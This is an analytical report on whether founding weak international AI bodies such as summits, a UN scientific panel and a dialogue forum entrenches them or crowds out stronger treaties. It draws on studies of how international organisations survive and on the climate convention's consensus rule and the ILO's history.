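# Lock-in and Crowding-Out Risks of Starting International AI Governance with Weak Institutions

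## What counts as a weak institution, and the argument in outline

Since 2023 governments have set up several international bodies to deal with artificial intelligence, which hold summits, publish expert reports and issue declarations. Hardly any of them can order a state to act, send inspectors into a laboratory or penalise anyone for ignoring their advice. Supporters often defend them as a first step towards a treaty with rules and inspections, perhaps run by something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Critics argue that a weak first body can make a strong one less likely, because it stays in place, takes up the time of the people who would have to negotiate something better, and lets reluctant governments say they are already dealing with the problem.

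The dispute is about the *weak start*, a strategy of founding a weak institution first and trying to strengthen or replace it later. A *weak institution* is an international body or agreement that can convene, study or recommend, but cannot bind, inspect or penalise states. Its *stronger successor* would be a later body or treaty on the same problem with binding rules, verification or enforcement, whether it replaces the weak one or grows out of it.

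### Institutions, mandates and soft law

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI that collects forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies, uses the word "institution" broadly. The term covers chartered organisations such as the World Health Organization, small secretariats that help states carry out a treaty, and loose groups of states such as the G7 and G20.

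*Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) gives working definitions that separate formal intergovernmental organisations, such as the World Health Organization, from informal ones, such as the G20. A *formal* organisation has at least three member states, a treaty, and a permanent secretariat or similar apparatus that organises regular meetings. An *informal* one also has at least three member states, and their representatives meet repeatedly and are senior enough to make political commitments, but it has no treaty or secretariat. Bodies often fall between the two, and the appendix to Vabulas and Snidal's dataset lists 235 borderline cases.

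States can choose to cooperate informally even on subjects they consider important. Of the 149 informal organisations in the dataset, 32 per cent deal with security, compared with 4 per cent of formal ones. Vabulas and Snidal argue that states guard their autonomy and secrets most closely on security, so they choose the form of cooperation that requires them to give up the least of either. If they are right, the habit of handling AI through summits may reflect how much governments think is at stake.

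In this report, a body's *mandate* is what its founding text allows it to do, on which subjects and by what decision rule. *Soft law* means declarations, guidelines and commitments that states adopt without being legally bound by them. A *framework convention* is a treaty that sets general duties and few specific obligations, and whose drafters expect later protocols to fill in the details.

### Weak in one respect, strong in another

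"Weak" is a coarse term because a body can lack one power and have another. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) splits the legal strength of an arrangement into three properties. *Obligation* is the degree to which a rule legally binds states. *Precision* is how unambiguously the rule states what they must do. *Delegation* is how much authority states have given a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret the rule, apply it or settle disputes about it.

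Each property comes in degrees and can vary independently of the others. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three, while the G7 is low on all three. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere binds its parties and is quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to any outside body. The World Bank has low obligation and precision but a fair amount of operational authority.

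Obligation itself comes in degrees. A treaty can be formally binding yet require little. The UN climate convention, for example, requires its parties to act on emissions but lets them take their own national priorities into account. Vagueness is harder to assess because its effect depends on who interprets the rule. States that interpret their own duties can use a vague rule to avoid them, while a court or agency can use it to expand its powers. European courts and officials built a large body of competition law on a few imprecise treaty articles.

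Abbott and colleagues leave content and effect out of their definition, with good reason. A declaration that binds nobody may have exactly the same substance as a treaty. And if "weak" meant "ineffective", weak institutions would achieve little by definition, and nobody could test whether they do.

An AI body's strength depends on its membership and budget as well as on the legal dimensions. *International AI Institutions* notes that a forum seeking consensus among very many states may be slow and end with a "lowest-common-denominator" agreement, while one that leaves out a major power, China being the usual example, risks a fractured regime. A body without its own money and staff depends on whoever provides them.

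Four present examples show how differently these strengths can combine:

- The AI summit series began in Britain in November 2023, when twenty-eight nations agreed, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), to commission an expert report on the state of the science. It comes close to a pure informal organisation, low on obligation, precision and delegation and without a permanent secretariat, and its main asset is the rank of the people who attend.
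- The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cannot bind anyone, but the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) did delegate something to it: forty experts, serving in a personal capacity, write a yearly "non-prescriptive" report on civilian AI and whatever thematic briefs they think necessary, with support from existing UN resources and voluntary donations.
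- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created, has the widest membership and the least authority, since governments and other interested parties meet for at most two days a year and two co-chairs write a summary.
- The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights is high on obligation and low on precision and delegation, and by October 2026 the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, a single ratification (by the European Union) and no date of entry into force.

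The convention is a borderline case. Once in force it will legally bind its parties, as the Council of Europe (2026) stresses, so it is not a weak institution in the full sense. But it is loose about private companies, and the declarations that parties have attached show how differently they may read the same article. Norway undertook to apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies, the European Union will do so through its own AI Act, and Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures".

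This kind of classification describes an institution at one moment, but the argument over weak starts is about how institutions change over time. Abbott and colleagues cite mixed evidence on this and take no position on whether arrangements tend to harden. The ozone regime went from a vague convention in 1985 to the precise and binding Montreal Protocol in 1987. The whaling regime stayed at about the same level of legalization for decades. International monetary rules became looser when states gave up fixed exchange rates.

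### How the worry entered the writing on AI

Much of the early writing on AI governance favoured a weak start, for practical reasons. *International AI Institutions* recounts that Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith, who proposed an International AI Organisation in 2018, wanted it to begin with little formality and to work through soft law. The Carnegie Endowment paper takes a similar position. It expects treaties to be impossible on many AI issues in the short and medium term, so it argues that progress has to start with non-binding agreements and norms, which existing and new organisations can gradually absorb.

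The main warning on the other side comes from Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* Canada and France had proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, but the United States vetoed it at the G7 in 2019, and the talks moved to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Writing just after this, Cihon, Maas and Kemp used the history of trade, environmental and labour institutions to examine whether one central organisation or a patchwork of bodies would govern AI better.

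They found that a central body concentrates political power, as the World Trade Organization does, and spares poorer states and civil society the cost of following dozens of forums. They weighed these advantages against slowness and brittleness. The brittleness argument, which is the one that matters for weak starts, runs roughly as follows.

International institutions are often *path-dependent*, meaning that early choices make later departures from them progressively harder. The International Labour Organization, for example, had great difficulty reforming its participation and rule-making in the 1990s. A central body also handles many issues, so its failure affects more of them than the failure of a narrower body would.

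The body can fail in two ways. It may collapse in public, and the collapse of a flagship AI institution could "strangle subsequent, more well-conceived proposals in the crib", because governments would lose confidence in multilateral work on AI, or in multilateral work generally. Or it may survive without achieving anything, in which case it "may become a blockade against better efforts". A patchwork is safer in this one respect, since all its parts would have to break, or fail to adapt, at the same time. Locking in an inadequate structure could therefore be "a fate worse than fragmentation". *Lock-in* results from path dependence, where an arrangement stays in place although most parties would now choose another.

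Elsewhere in the paper they add that, if the real obstacle is rivalry between great powers, a new central organisation could make things worse by diluting scarce political attention and drawing discussion away from more experienced bodies. They write that brittleness depends on design and that sunset clauses, periodic renegotiation and modular expansion have often kept institutions adaptable, so they do not treat these problems as inevitable.

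Cihon and colleagues were writing about badly designed central bodies, and some parts of their argument apply better than others to deliberately weak ones. The blockade point carries over most easily, since a powerless body can occupy a subject as well as a badly designed one can. The point about public failure requires a prominent body of which people expected much, and a two-day annual dialogue may disappoint almost nobody. The point about brittleness may even favour weak bodies. They suggest that the qualities that give a central body its power can also make it rigid, so a body with little power might adapt more easily, and the labour organisation they cite is an old formal institution with a treaty and a large staff. They also consider the experience of existing, often modest bodies worth protecting, which is close to what defenders of a weak start believe. The present AI landscape of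 summits, panels and dialogues also looks more like the patchwork they preferred than like the badly designed central body they warned about.

*Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) applied the concern about central bodies to new AI institutions of any kind. Stix reasons that institutions are hard to change, and that governments facing a sudden development tend to use existing institutions and texts because that is quicker than creating new ones. Nobody can forecast AI well enough to know which institutions the next decades will require. The early ones will therefore "constrain or catalyse" what comes after, and Stix asks founders to decide carefully on an institution's purpose, geography (who belongs and how far its jurisdiction reaches) and capacity (its people and infrastructure).

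Stix makes two points that people tend to omit when they cite the paper as a warning. First, path dependence can help ("catalyse") as well as harm, so it alone gives no reason to expect harm rather than help. Second, deciding *not* to found an institution also has a lock-in effect, so waiting does not avoid the problem.

### Four claims

The debate comes down to four claims about probability. Let *p*₁ be the chance that a stronger successor exists by some date if states found a weak institution now, and *p*₀ the chance if they do not. Entrenchment, lost attention and easier refusal would each push *p*₁ below *p*₀, while groundwork would push it above. A single body can have all four effects at once, so the question is which are larger. Estimating *p*₀ is difficult because no one observes what states would have done without the body they founded.

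**The entrenchment claim** concerns the body itself.

1. Once a body exists, its staff and the officials who attend it gain from keeping it.
2. Its mandate is hard to change, because members who dislike a stronger one can usually block the amendment.
3. A stronger successor has to come either through that mandate or in that body's place.
4. So founding a weak institution makes a stronger successor less likely.

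*Entrenchment* means that a body outlives its usefulness. This is different from its rules becoming frozen, and the two need separate evidence. Evidence of entrenchment comes from figures on how long international organisations last after their work has dried up, and evidence of frozen rules comes from histories of how often members rewrite founding texts. Neither would be enough without the third premise, that an existing body can keep states from creating another, and this premise looks like the shakiest. Stix takes up other scholars' suggestion that it is sometimes easier to add a new institution than to change or dismantle an old one. If states can do that, an entrenched body wastes money but doesn't prevent a new one. The most relevant evidence is therefore cases in which governments dropped a proposal because an existing body already covered the subject.

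Some observers expect weak bodies to fade instead. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that scientific bodies that fail to keep a balance between political legitimacy and scientific credibility "lose authority and wither".

**The attention claim** concerns everyone around the body.

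1. Ministers, diplomats, campaigners and voters have limited time and concern to spend on AI governance.
2. A weak institution uses some of it up, and may persuade people that someone is dealing with the problem.
3. Without the weak institution, that effort would have gone to a stronger measure.
4. So the weak institution reduces the support available for the stronger one.

This is *crowding out*, a fall in the effort, attention or support available for a strong measure because a weak one exists. Experimenters can test part of it directly by offering some people a weak policy and measuring whether their support for a strong one drops. The third premise needs evidence from real negotiations, such as records of how delegations divided their time. A summit that puts AI on the front pages may also create more attention than it uses up, so the total amount of attention is not obviously fixed.

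**The refusal claim** is about strategy.

1. Some states whose participation a strong treaty needs do not want one.
2. Open refusal costs them something, with their own public or with other governments.
3. Pointing to an existing process costs less.
4. So a weak institution makes refusal cheaper, and states refuse more.

The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov calls a body "empty" when its mandate excludes making or carrying out policy, and "decoy" when governments use it to deflect demands for real policy. Evidence that a weak body deflects such demands would come from negotiating records in which opponents of a treaty cite the body as their reason. The strongest evidence would come from states that had been wavering, because a state that was always going to refuse would only be using the body as an excuse. The American veto of 2019 is a reason for caution, because the United States rejected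 even a study panel, which was all Canada and France had proposed.

**The groundwork claim** is the case for the weak start.

1. A stronger institution needs agreed facts, shared definitions, trained officials and some trust among its members.
2. These take years to build, and a weak institution builds them.
3. States will accept a weak institution sooner than a strong one.
4. So a weak start makes a stronger successor more likely, or at least brings it forward.

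Good evidence for this claim would be a later treaty that took over the weak body's staff, data, measurement methods or draft text. Showing only that the treaty came later is not enough. The ozone protocol followed the ozone convention by two years, but growing alarm about the ozone layer could have produced both. A fair test also has to count the weak institutions that were never followed by a stronger one. These are easy to overlook because historians of successful treaties start from the treaty and work backwards.

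## Why international bodies outlast their usefulness, and how often they do

The entrenchment claim depends on why governments would keep a body that most of them no longer think much of. The usual explanation is *increasing returns*, which the economist Brian Arthur used in the 1980s to show how an inferior technology can hold a market against a better one. Each new user makes the technology more attractive to the next, so a small early lead grows until rivals cannot catch up. Arthur traced the effect to four sources, and the political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that political institutions have all of them.

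### Why staying gets easier

Set-up costs come first. States negotiate a founding text, find money and hire people once, and after that another meeting takes little extra money or effort. Delegates then learn how the procedures work and whom to call, and staff get better at writing reports that ministers will read. Only part of this skill carries over to a new body. Coordination adds to the effect as membership grows. For example, a shared format for reporting AI incidents is worth more to each government when more governments use it, and a government that leaves alone loses that benefit. Finally, officials who expect the body to exist in ten years send good people to it and write national rules to fit it, which makes it more likely to last.

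Pierson thought that politics was more prone to lock-in than markets are. A firm with a bad product loses money and notices. Governments have no price signal to show how well an intergovernmental forum is doing, and a minister who pays for a better forum now will probably have left office before it works.

Robert Keohane, a scholar of international relations, argued in 1984 that institutions can outlive the conditions that produced them because they are easier to maintain than to build. An existing body can also take on another issue more easily than a new body could, which gives governments a reason to bring new problems to old forums.

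The cost that matters here is the cost of building a new body, not the money already spent on the old one. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) separates the two. States that want to replace an organisation have to count what the new one will cost, and the more elaborate the old one is, the more they have to rebuild. States that only want to close an organisation cannot recover the original investment whether or not they do, so it should not deter them.

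International bodies also survive because their staff want them to continue. Staff look for a new task when the first one runs out, and they can raise money. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency lobbied other governments to pledge more and stayed open. These efforts require a secretariat, though, and several of the weak AI bodies hardly have one.

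### An example with numbers

Suppose a group of states runs an expert panel on AI that is worth 10 units a year to them, after dues. They could replace it with an inspectorate, which would cost 20 units once to negotiate and staff. The inspectorate would be worth only 6 units a year for its first two years, while the inspectors learn the job, and 13 a year after that. The states look ten years ahead and, to keep the arithmetic simple, weigh every year equally.

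Keeping the panel gives them 10 × 10 = 100. Switching gives them 2 × 6 + 8 × 13 − 20 = 96. They therefore keep the panel, even though the new body would give them 3 more units a year once it was running properly.

That alone is not lock-in, because the same states might have rejected the inspectorate even with no panel in place. Suppose a new panel costs 5 to found and is worth 8 a year for its first two years, then 10 a year. Over ten years it gives 2 × 8 + 8 × 10 − 5 = 91, which is less than the inspectorate's 96, so states starting without a panel would have chosen the inspectorate.

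| Starting point | Panel, ten-year value | Inspectorate, ten-year value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No body exists | 91 | 96 | Inspectorate |
| Panel already running | 100 | 96 | Panel |

So the weak start changes the outcome here, but only within limits. The existing panel has an edge of 9 units over a new one, which equals what the states put into it (5 in founding costs and 4 in the two lean years). An existing body changes the decision only if the alternative's advantage, with both starting from scratch, is smaller than what states have already put into the existing one. With these numbers, the panel makes a difference only if the inspectorate's value in a normal year is between about 12.4 and 13.5. Below that range the states would not have chosen an inspectorate anyway, and above it they switch to one despite the panel. The range is narrower if the panel's founding costs were lower.

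Learning widens the gap again, because if practice raises the panel's value from 10 to 11 a year, keeping it yields 110 over ten years, while switching to the inspectorate still yields 96. Over fifteen years without that learning, the panel yields 150 and the inspectorate 161, so the states switch. They would also switch after an accident that raised the value of inspections to 15 a year, since the ten-year totals would then be 100 for the panel and 112 for the inspectorate.

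The example treats the states as a single decision-maker, which real member states are not. It also assumes that the panel must close before the inspectorate opens. If both could run at once, the states would lose nothing while the inspectors learned, and could replace the panel even more easily.

Governments may never make such a calculation. In *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013), Joseph Jupille, Walter Mattli and Duncan Snidal argue that states with a new problem first use the body that already deals with the subject. If it does badly, they try another existing body, then try to change one, and create a new one only as a last resort. They stop at the first result that is good enough. As Debre and Dijkstra summarise the argument, states stick with the "devil they know" while results stay above some minimum.

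This mechanism is more worrying for a weak start than switching costs are, because a weak body only has to be tolerable to keep a better one off the agenda. If the states in the example are content with anything above 9 units a year, they never work out what an inspectorate would be worth, so it makes no difference whether the answer is 13 or 15.

### How often organisations die

International organisations have died more often than these theories suggest. Read strictly, the theories predict that such organisations rarely die and that states rarely start afresh.

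Debre and Dijkstra take their baseline from a count by the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, who traced 561 formal organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had ceased to exist. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and half of them ended within twenty years of founding.

How these organisations ended matters more for a weak start than how many ended. States dissolved 58, let 48 lapse into inactivity and merged 40 into other organisations. They replaced another 61 with a successor that had a substantially different mandate or membership, as when the United Nations succeeded the League of Nations. So states have repeatedly built a new organisation instead of reforming the old one, contrary to what Keohane expected. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that states may do this to get around members who block reform. If so, it bears directly on the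 entrenchment claim's doubtful third premise, that an existing body can keep states from creating another.

Her figures also vary by subject. Technical and scientific organisations ended less often than economic ones, and those that did end were more often merged or replaced, so their work continued elsewhere. Security organisations tended to end outright, usually when war or a shift in power removed their purpose. An expert panel on AI looks like a technical body, which would make it likely to last but also put it in the group that states most readily replace. An inspectorate between rival powers would look more like a security body.

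One part of this study does support the idea of lock-in. Organisations are less likely to die as they age, or if they have a large, worldwide membership, so a stable core of old organisations survives while many others come and go. Some of that core, such as the telegraph and postal unions of the nineteenth century, were the first in their field. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks they may have kept rivals out by writing the standards that any newcomer would have had to follow. This is plausible, though her data show only that these organisations lasted. The explanation also fits a standard-setter better than a forum that issues an annual summary.

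### Which organisations survive

Debre and Dijkstra studied what distinguishes international organisations that survive. They followed 150 formal organisations, most of them drawn at random within categories of region and subject, from 1815 to 2014. By 2014, 89 still existed, 36 had ended, 16 had been replaced by a new organisation and 9 had become part of an existing one. The researchers fitted a survival model, which estimates how much each feature of an organisation raises or lowers its risk of ending in a given year, holding the other features constant.

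Staff size had the clearest effect on whether an organisation died. In the model for the years since 1945, organisations with more than fifty permanent staff had about a ninth of the risk of dying that smaller ones had. Only four large organisations in the sample died, and three of them died when a political order collapsed: the Rhineland Commission, the League of Nations and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, was the closest to AI in subject. It closed because its field was changing quickly and UNESCO was competing with it.

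The important factor in *replacement* was how much structure and authority states had built into the organisation, including powers such as settling disputes. Organisations with little of either were about five times as likely to be replaced in a given year as the rest. Disagreement among members also raised the chance of replacement, while a large staff gave no measurable protection against it.

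This counts against the expectation that weak bodies will entrench themselves. Weak institutions typically have few staff and little structure, and organisations like that in this sample tended to die earlier and be easier to replace. Large organisations with real powers are the ones states find hard to get rid of, which is roughly what Cihon and colleagues feared from a central AI body.

The estimates are rough, however. The model rests on only sixteen replacements, so "five times" could easily be three or ten. Debre and Dijkstra coded an organisation as small when old records gave no sign of a sizeable secretariat. That was reasonable, but it probably put some larger, poorly documented dead organisations in the small group and so made staff look more protective than they are. Governments may also give more staff to the organisations they most want to keep. Debre and Dijkstra accept that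 staff size can reflect states' investment, and they claim only an association.

They also found no reliable effect on survival from clauses that make a treaty flexible, such as amendment procedures, sunset clauses and rights of withdrawal. Most founding treaties contain provisions for amendment and withdrawal, so there was little variation to compare. The result is compatible with the view of Cihon and colleagues that such clauses keep institutions adaptable, because an organisation can survive without adapting or close despite adapting well.

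### Alive on paper

Counting only the organisations that have died misses those that carry on without achieving anything, which are the clearest cases of entrenchment. Gray (2018) tried to count them in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, a study covering 1948 to 2013 of seventy organisations that promote free trade among their members. Gray classes about 52 per cent as alive, 10 per cent as dead and 38 per cent as "zombies", which keep up some activity but make no progress on their mandate.

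Gray uses a gravity model to predict how much an organisation's members should trade with each other, based on the size of their economies, the distance between their capitals, and whether they share a border, a language or a colonial past. Gray then codes the organisation as a zombie in any year when it shows some activity but its members trade less than predicted, and as dead in any year when it shows no activity.

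Gray attributes the difference to staffing. Organisations stay active when they can hire good staff and let them use their own judgement. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was fairly well off. As the city became poorer and more dangerous, the secretariat struggled to fill its senior posts.

The 38 per cent figure is probably best read as a sign that zombies are common, not as a rate to apply elsewhere. A model of average trade will always leave many groups of countries below its prediction, including some with effective organisations. The measure also ignores work outside trade. The West African organisation ECOWAS never freed trade much, but after 1990 it turned to security and built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping force.

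The method would also be hard to transfer to AI because a trade organisation promises something outsiders can measure, but a panel mandated to write a yearly report fulfils its mandate by writing the report, and a dialogue does so by meeting. Judged by their own founding texts, such bodies could continue for decades without counting as zombies, however little anyone used what they produced. To call one useless, a critic has to apply an outside standard, such as whether any government changed a rule because of it.

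### Cheap to drop and cheap to keep

All these figures concern formal organisations that states founded directly and gave a secretariat. Few of the AI bodies fit that description. The General Assembly created the UN panel and the Global Dialogue, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left such offshoots out of her count because states usually belong to them as members of the parent organisation, without making a treaty, so the offshoots may begin and end for different reasons. An earlier study of the years 1981 to 1992 found that offshoots ceased to exist at a markedly higher rate than organisations that states founded themselves. The AI summits are informal, and these data do not cover them.

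Theory suggests that informal bodies should be even easier to get rid of. *Choosing low-cost institutions in global governance* (Abbott and Faude, 2020) groups them with networks of officials and public–private partnerships as "low-cost institutions", which cost less than treaty organisations to create, run, change and leave, and require members to give up less sovereignty. Abbott and Faude infer that the availability of such institutions weakens the bias towards the status quo, because creating a new body is no longer the last resort that Jupille, Mattli and Snidal describe. In the example above, a panel that cost nothing to found would have an advantage of 4 units over a new body instead of 9, all from the two lean years, so it would keep states from choosing an inspectorate in fewer cases.

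Yet most informal bodies last. Of the 149 in Vabulas and Snidal's dataset, 130 still existed in some form in 2017, and the other 19 (13 per cent) had ended without a replacement. The 94 that had stayed purely informal were 19 years old on average. The G7, which began as a single meeting in 1975, still meets, and the Zangger Committee, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, was nearly fifty years old in 2017.

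Informal bodies seem to last about as well as formal ones, despite the gap between this 13 per cent and the 39 per cent for formal organisations. The 39 per cent includes organisations that merged or had a successor. Only about 110 of the 561 formal organisations, or 20 per cent, ended with nothing in their place. The 13 per cent understates how often informal bodies end, because many are young and Vabulas and Snidal generally count one as dead only after ten years without activity. A recent one may have stopped meeting without yet being counted. With a five-year limit, the figure rises to 18 per cent. Some short-lived informal groups are probably also missing from the dataset because they left few traces.

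Even that is surprising for bodies with no staff to defend them and no treaty to keep them going. Vabulas and Snidal point to flexibility, since members can give an informal group a new purpose without asking a bureaucracy. France, Germany and Poland set up the Weimar Triangle in 1991 to help with reconciliation and later used it to support Poland's entry into the European Union. They used it less after 2015, but in 2018 Germany tried to revive it for talks on energy, Russia and refugees.

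Informal bodies may also last because those that are easy to leave are usually easy to keep. A yearly meeting takes two days of a minister's time, while ending it would offend whoever is next in line to host. Abbott and Faude can therefore be right that informal bodies are easy to leave, even though few of them disband. The members of a long-lived informal body are not necessarily locked in, and may simply have had no reason to end it.

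It is less clear what happens when states do want something else. Abbott and Faude add that low-cost institutions give more influence to government leaders, officials and campaigners, who then have an incentive to create more low-cost institutions instead of treaty-based ones. Because these institutions are easy to create, the result could be a series of weak bodies, each easily replaced by another of the same kind.

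According to Vabulas and Snidal, 36 of the 149 informal bodies became more formal: 21 gained a permanent secretariat, 4 a treaty, and 11 both. These 11 include the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the security conference that became the OSCE. Only about one informal body in fourteen therefore formalised fully, and doing so took more than twenty years on average and 122 years for the inter-American system. Even these bodies do not all count as stronger successors, since a body can have a treaty and a secretariat without the power to inspect.

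### What survival rates leave out

These numbers don't show whether a surviving body prevented a better one. Suppose a panel meets for thirty years and no inspectorate is ever created. Governments may have cited the panel as a reason to reject inspections each time somebody proposed them. Or too few governments may ever have wanted inspections, and the panel was the most anyone could get. A dataset would record one surviving organisation in either case.

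Deaths and replacements are also hard to interpret. The League of Nations counts as a body replaced by a stronger one, but that took a world war, and we can't tell from a survival curve whether something better would have come sooner without the League. A successor may also be no stronger than the body it replaces. Gray describes how economic cooperation in Central Asia went through five transformations in twenty years, in which the names changed but the substance changed little.

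The larger problem is that the datasets count only organisations, so they miss the proposals that governments dropped, which are what the entrenchment claim is about. A better test would take subjects on which somebody formally proposed a body with binding powers, and compare how often the proposal succeeded when a weak body already covered the subject and when none did. The test would still have to account for the fact that states tend to choose weak bodies where agreement is hard, because proposals for binding powers would do worse on those subjects even if the weak bodies had no effect.

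Survival figures also do not distinguish a body that rewrites its mandate every few years from one whose rules have not changed since its founding, though only the first has much chance of growing into a stronger successor.

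## How founding rules stay fixed while a body survives

ECOWAS survived by turning from trade to security. Members of the UN climate convention still meet almost every year, but since 1995 they have failed to agree on voting rules. When members cannot rewrite a body's mandate, a stronger successor has to replace the body or bypass it.

### What makes a mandate hard to change

Consensus is the most direct obstacle to changing a body's rules. If every member has to accept a change, any state that benefits from the body's weakness can block a stronger mandate on its own. Large memberships make this worse. Suppose each of the climate convention's 198 parties independently has a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal. The chance that all of them accept it is about 14 per cent (0.99^198), while a two-thirds vote would almost certainly pass. Governments bargain and move in blocs, so the true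 odds of consensus are probably better, but they depend heavily on the one or two governments that care most about stopping the proposal.

Founding texts also sort members into categories with different seats or duties. Members that benefit from a category will defend it, and often must consent before anyone can change it.

Definitions of the subject cause a different problem, because they leave out whatever the founders did not foresee. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls substances that damage the ozone layer. Companies replaced many of these with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not harm ozone but are potent greenhouse gases. Cihon and colleagues point out that the protocol encouraged their use, and members took nearly three decades to agree on an amendment restricting them. The UN's AI panel is similarly limited to reporting on civilian AI. That limit should be easier to change, at least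 formally, because a General Assembly resolution set it and the Assembly can decide by majority vote.

Drafters also copy clauses from earlier agreements to avoid arguing over new ones, so a design can spread to problems it does not suit.

### The climate convention's missing voting rule

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), signed in 1992, left its rules of procedure to the first Conference of the Parties (COP), the members' regular meeting, and required the COP to adopt them by consensus. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) reports that the secretariat drafted rules on the usual UN pattern, modelled on those of the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, the ozone treaties and the General Assembly. Under draft rule 42, members would seek consensus and, if every effort failed, decide by a two-thirds vote.

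Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters objected to majority voting in the run-up to the first COP, in Berlin in 1995. Germany and an alliance of small island states had already tabled draft protocols with binding emission targets for developed countries, and a consensus rule would let the oil exporters block those protocols. American lobbyists with links to fossil fuel and car companies advised the exporters and openly passed them notes during sessions, until the chair barred anyone without a government badge from the floor.

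The United States and France also wanted a veto. They insisted on consensus for decisions about money, because recipient countries could otherwise outvote the donors. The oil exporters then proposed a three-quarters majority for all decisions, including those about money, knowing the donors would refuse. According to a 1996 UNFCCC document, the COP applied the draft rules, except rule 42 on voting, without adopting them. With no voting rule in force, consensus applies by default.

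Members have had ways to adopt a voting rule. In 1996 Zimbabwe, which held the presidency, collected alternatives that included a seven-eighths majority. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed writing a voting rule into the convention itself, which members can amend by a three-quarters vote. But each government would have to ratify the amendment, so the new rule could bind some members and not others. After two rounds of consultations the proposal still lacked support, and the COP has not discussed it since 2018.

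At COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, members set the proposal aside again, as the blogger Tony Goodfellow (2026) reports in *The COP we need*. They also failed to agree on a separate agenda item about decision-making. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that this item moves to the following year's agenda under draft rule 16, one of the rules members have never adopted.

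This may not be lock-in, because three-quarters of the members could pass the amendment if they wanted a voting rule enough to force the matter. Depledge notes that parties are extremely reluctant to vote even on procedural questions where the rules plainly allow it. Consensus began because of a deadlock and seems to have become a habit that many governments find comfortable.

The effect of the missing voting rule on later talks is also hard to measure. Members adopted both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement without one, but Depledge describes countless decisions that a handful of objectors delayed or watered down. Climate Home News' opinion piece *To reform climate COPs, we should start with the voting rules* argues that voting would "almost certainly" have produced much stronger language. That is plausible, but an oil exporter that lost a vote would not have to pump less oil. The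 news site Grist gives the usual defence of consensus, that governments are more likely to carry out what they have accepted. It adds that most of this benefit comes from seeking consensus, which treaties with voting rules also call for before a vote.

States that want stronger action can also use the veto. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the main agreement at Antalya, which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. According to Goodfellow's *The COP We Need #6* (2026), Panama had warned in a letter that it would object to any decision that left the rules of engagement unchanged, and it asked for simple-majority votes when consensus fails. Panama was threatening to use its veto to weaken every state's veto. But a veto can only preserve the status quo, which is weak in a weak body,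 so ambitious states can use it to block a bad text but not to get a good one.

### The 1992 country lists

The climate convention also divided its members into groups with different duties. Annex I listed the industrialised countries, which were the OECD members at the time and the former communist states of Europe. Under the convention, they were to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. A shorter list, Annex II, contained those that also had to help pay for action in poorer countries. All other members had only general duties, such as reporting.

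The lists reflected the world economy of 1992, and the convention does not automatically move a country when it grows rich. Members can add a country to either list only with that country's approval. South Korea, which joined the OECD in 1996, stayed off both lists, as did Singapore and Qatar. Countries did move when they wanted to. Turkey, which was on both lists because it belonged to the OECD, asked for years to leave Annex II and succeeded in 2001.

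Later negotiators built on the lists. The first COP agreed to negotiate a protocol with no new commitments for countries outside Annex I, so the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for Annex I countries. A few months before Kyoto, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that bound the United States without also binding developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. China became the world's largest emitter in the following decade without a Kyoto target. The Paris Agreement of 2015 asked every member for an emissions pledge, whichever list it was on, but governments still argue over who has to pay.

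Members therefore worked around the lists after 23 years without abolishing them. The lists probably delayed a general agreement by giving fast-growing economies a legal reason to refuse targets. But without some such division, many developing countries would not have joined in 1992, and there might have been no agreement at all. Those countries had a reasonable argument for it, since rich countries had produced most past emissions.

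### A century of three-way representation

The International Labour Organization (ILO), Cihon and colleagues' example of path dependence, shows that a majority voting rule is not enough to prevent freezing. The ILO is stronger than the AI bodies in that its conventions bind the states that ratify them. Its founders in 1919 gave governments half the seats and divided the rest equally between trade unions and employers' associations. A new convention needs two-thirds of the votes, so neither unions nor employers can formally block one. But the conference overrides either group only in exceptional circumstances, so the allocation of seats gives each a veto in practice.

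By the 1990s few governments were ratifying ILO conventions. A typical convention had fewer than thirteen ratifications five years after adoption. *Pathology of Path Dependency?* (Baccaro and Mele, 2012) uses the organisation's archives to follow two directors-general who tried to change course.

In 1997 Michel Hansenne, Director-General of the International Labour Organization (ILO), proposed that a country could put a "social label" on everything it produced if it accepted ILO inspections of its working conditions. Developing countries saw this as disguised protectionism. Employers argued that the ILO had no mandate to join labelling schemes run by campaign groups, and only the unions clearly supported the idea. After two years of discussion, the governing body limited the staff to giving information and advice, and the proposal disappeared in 1999.

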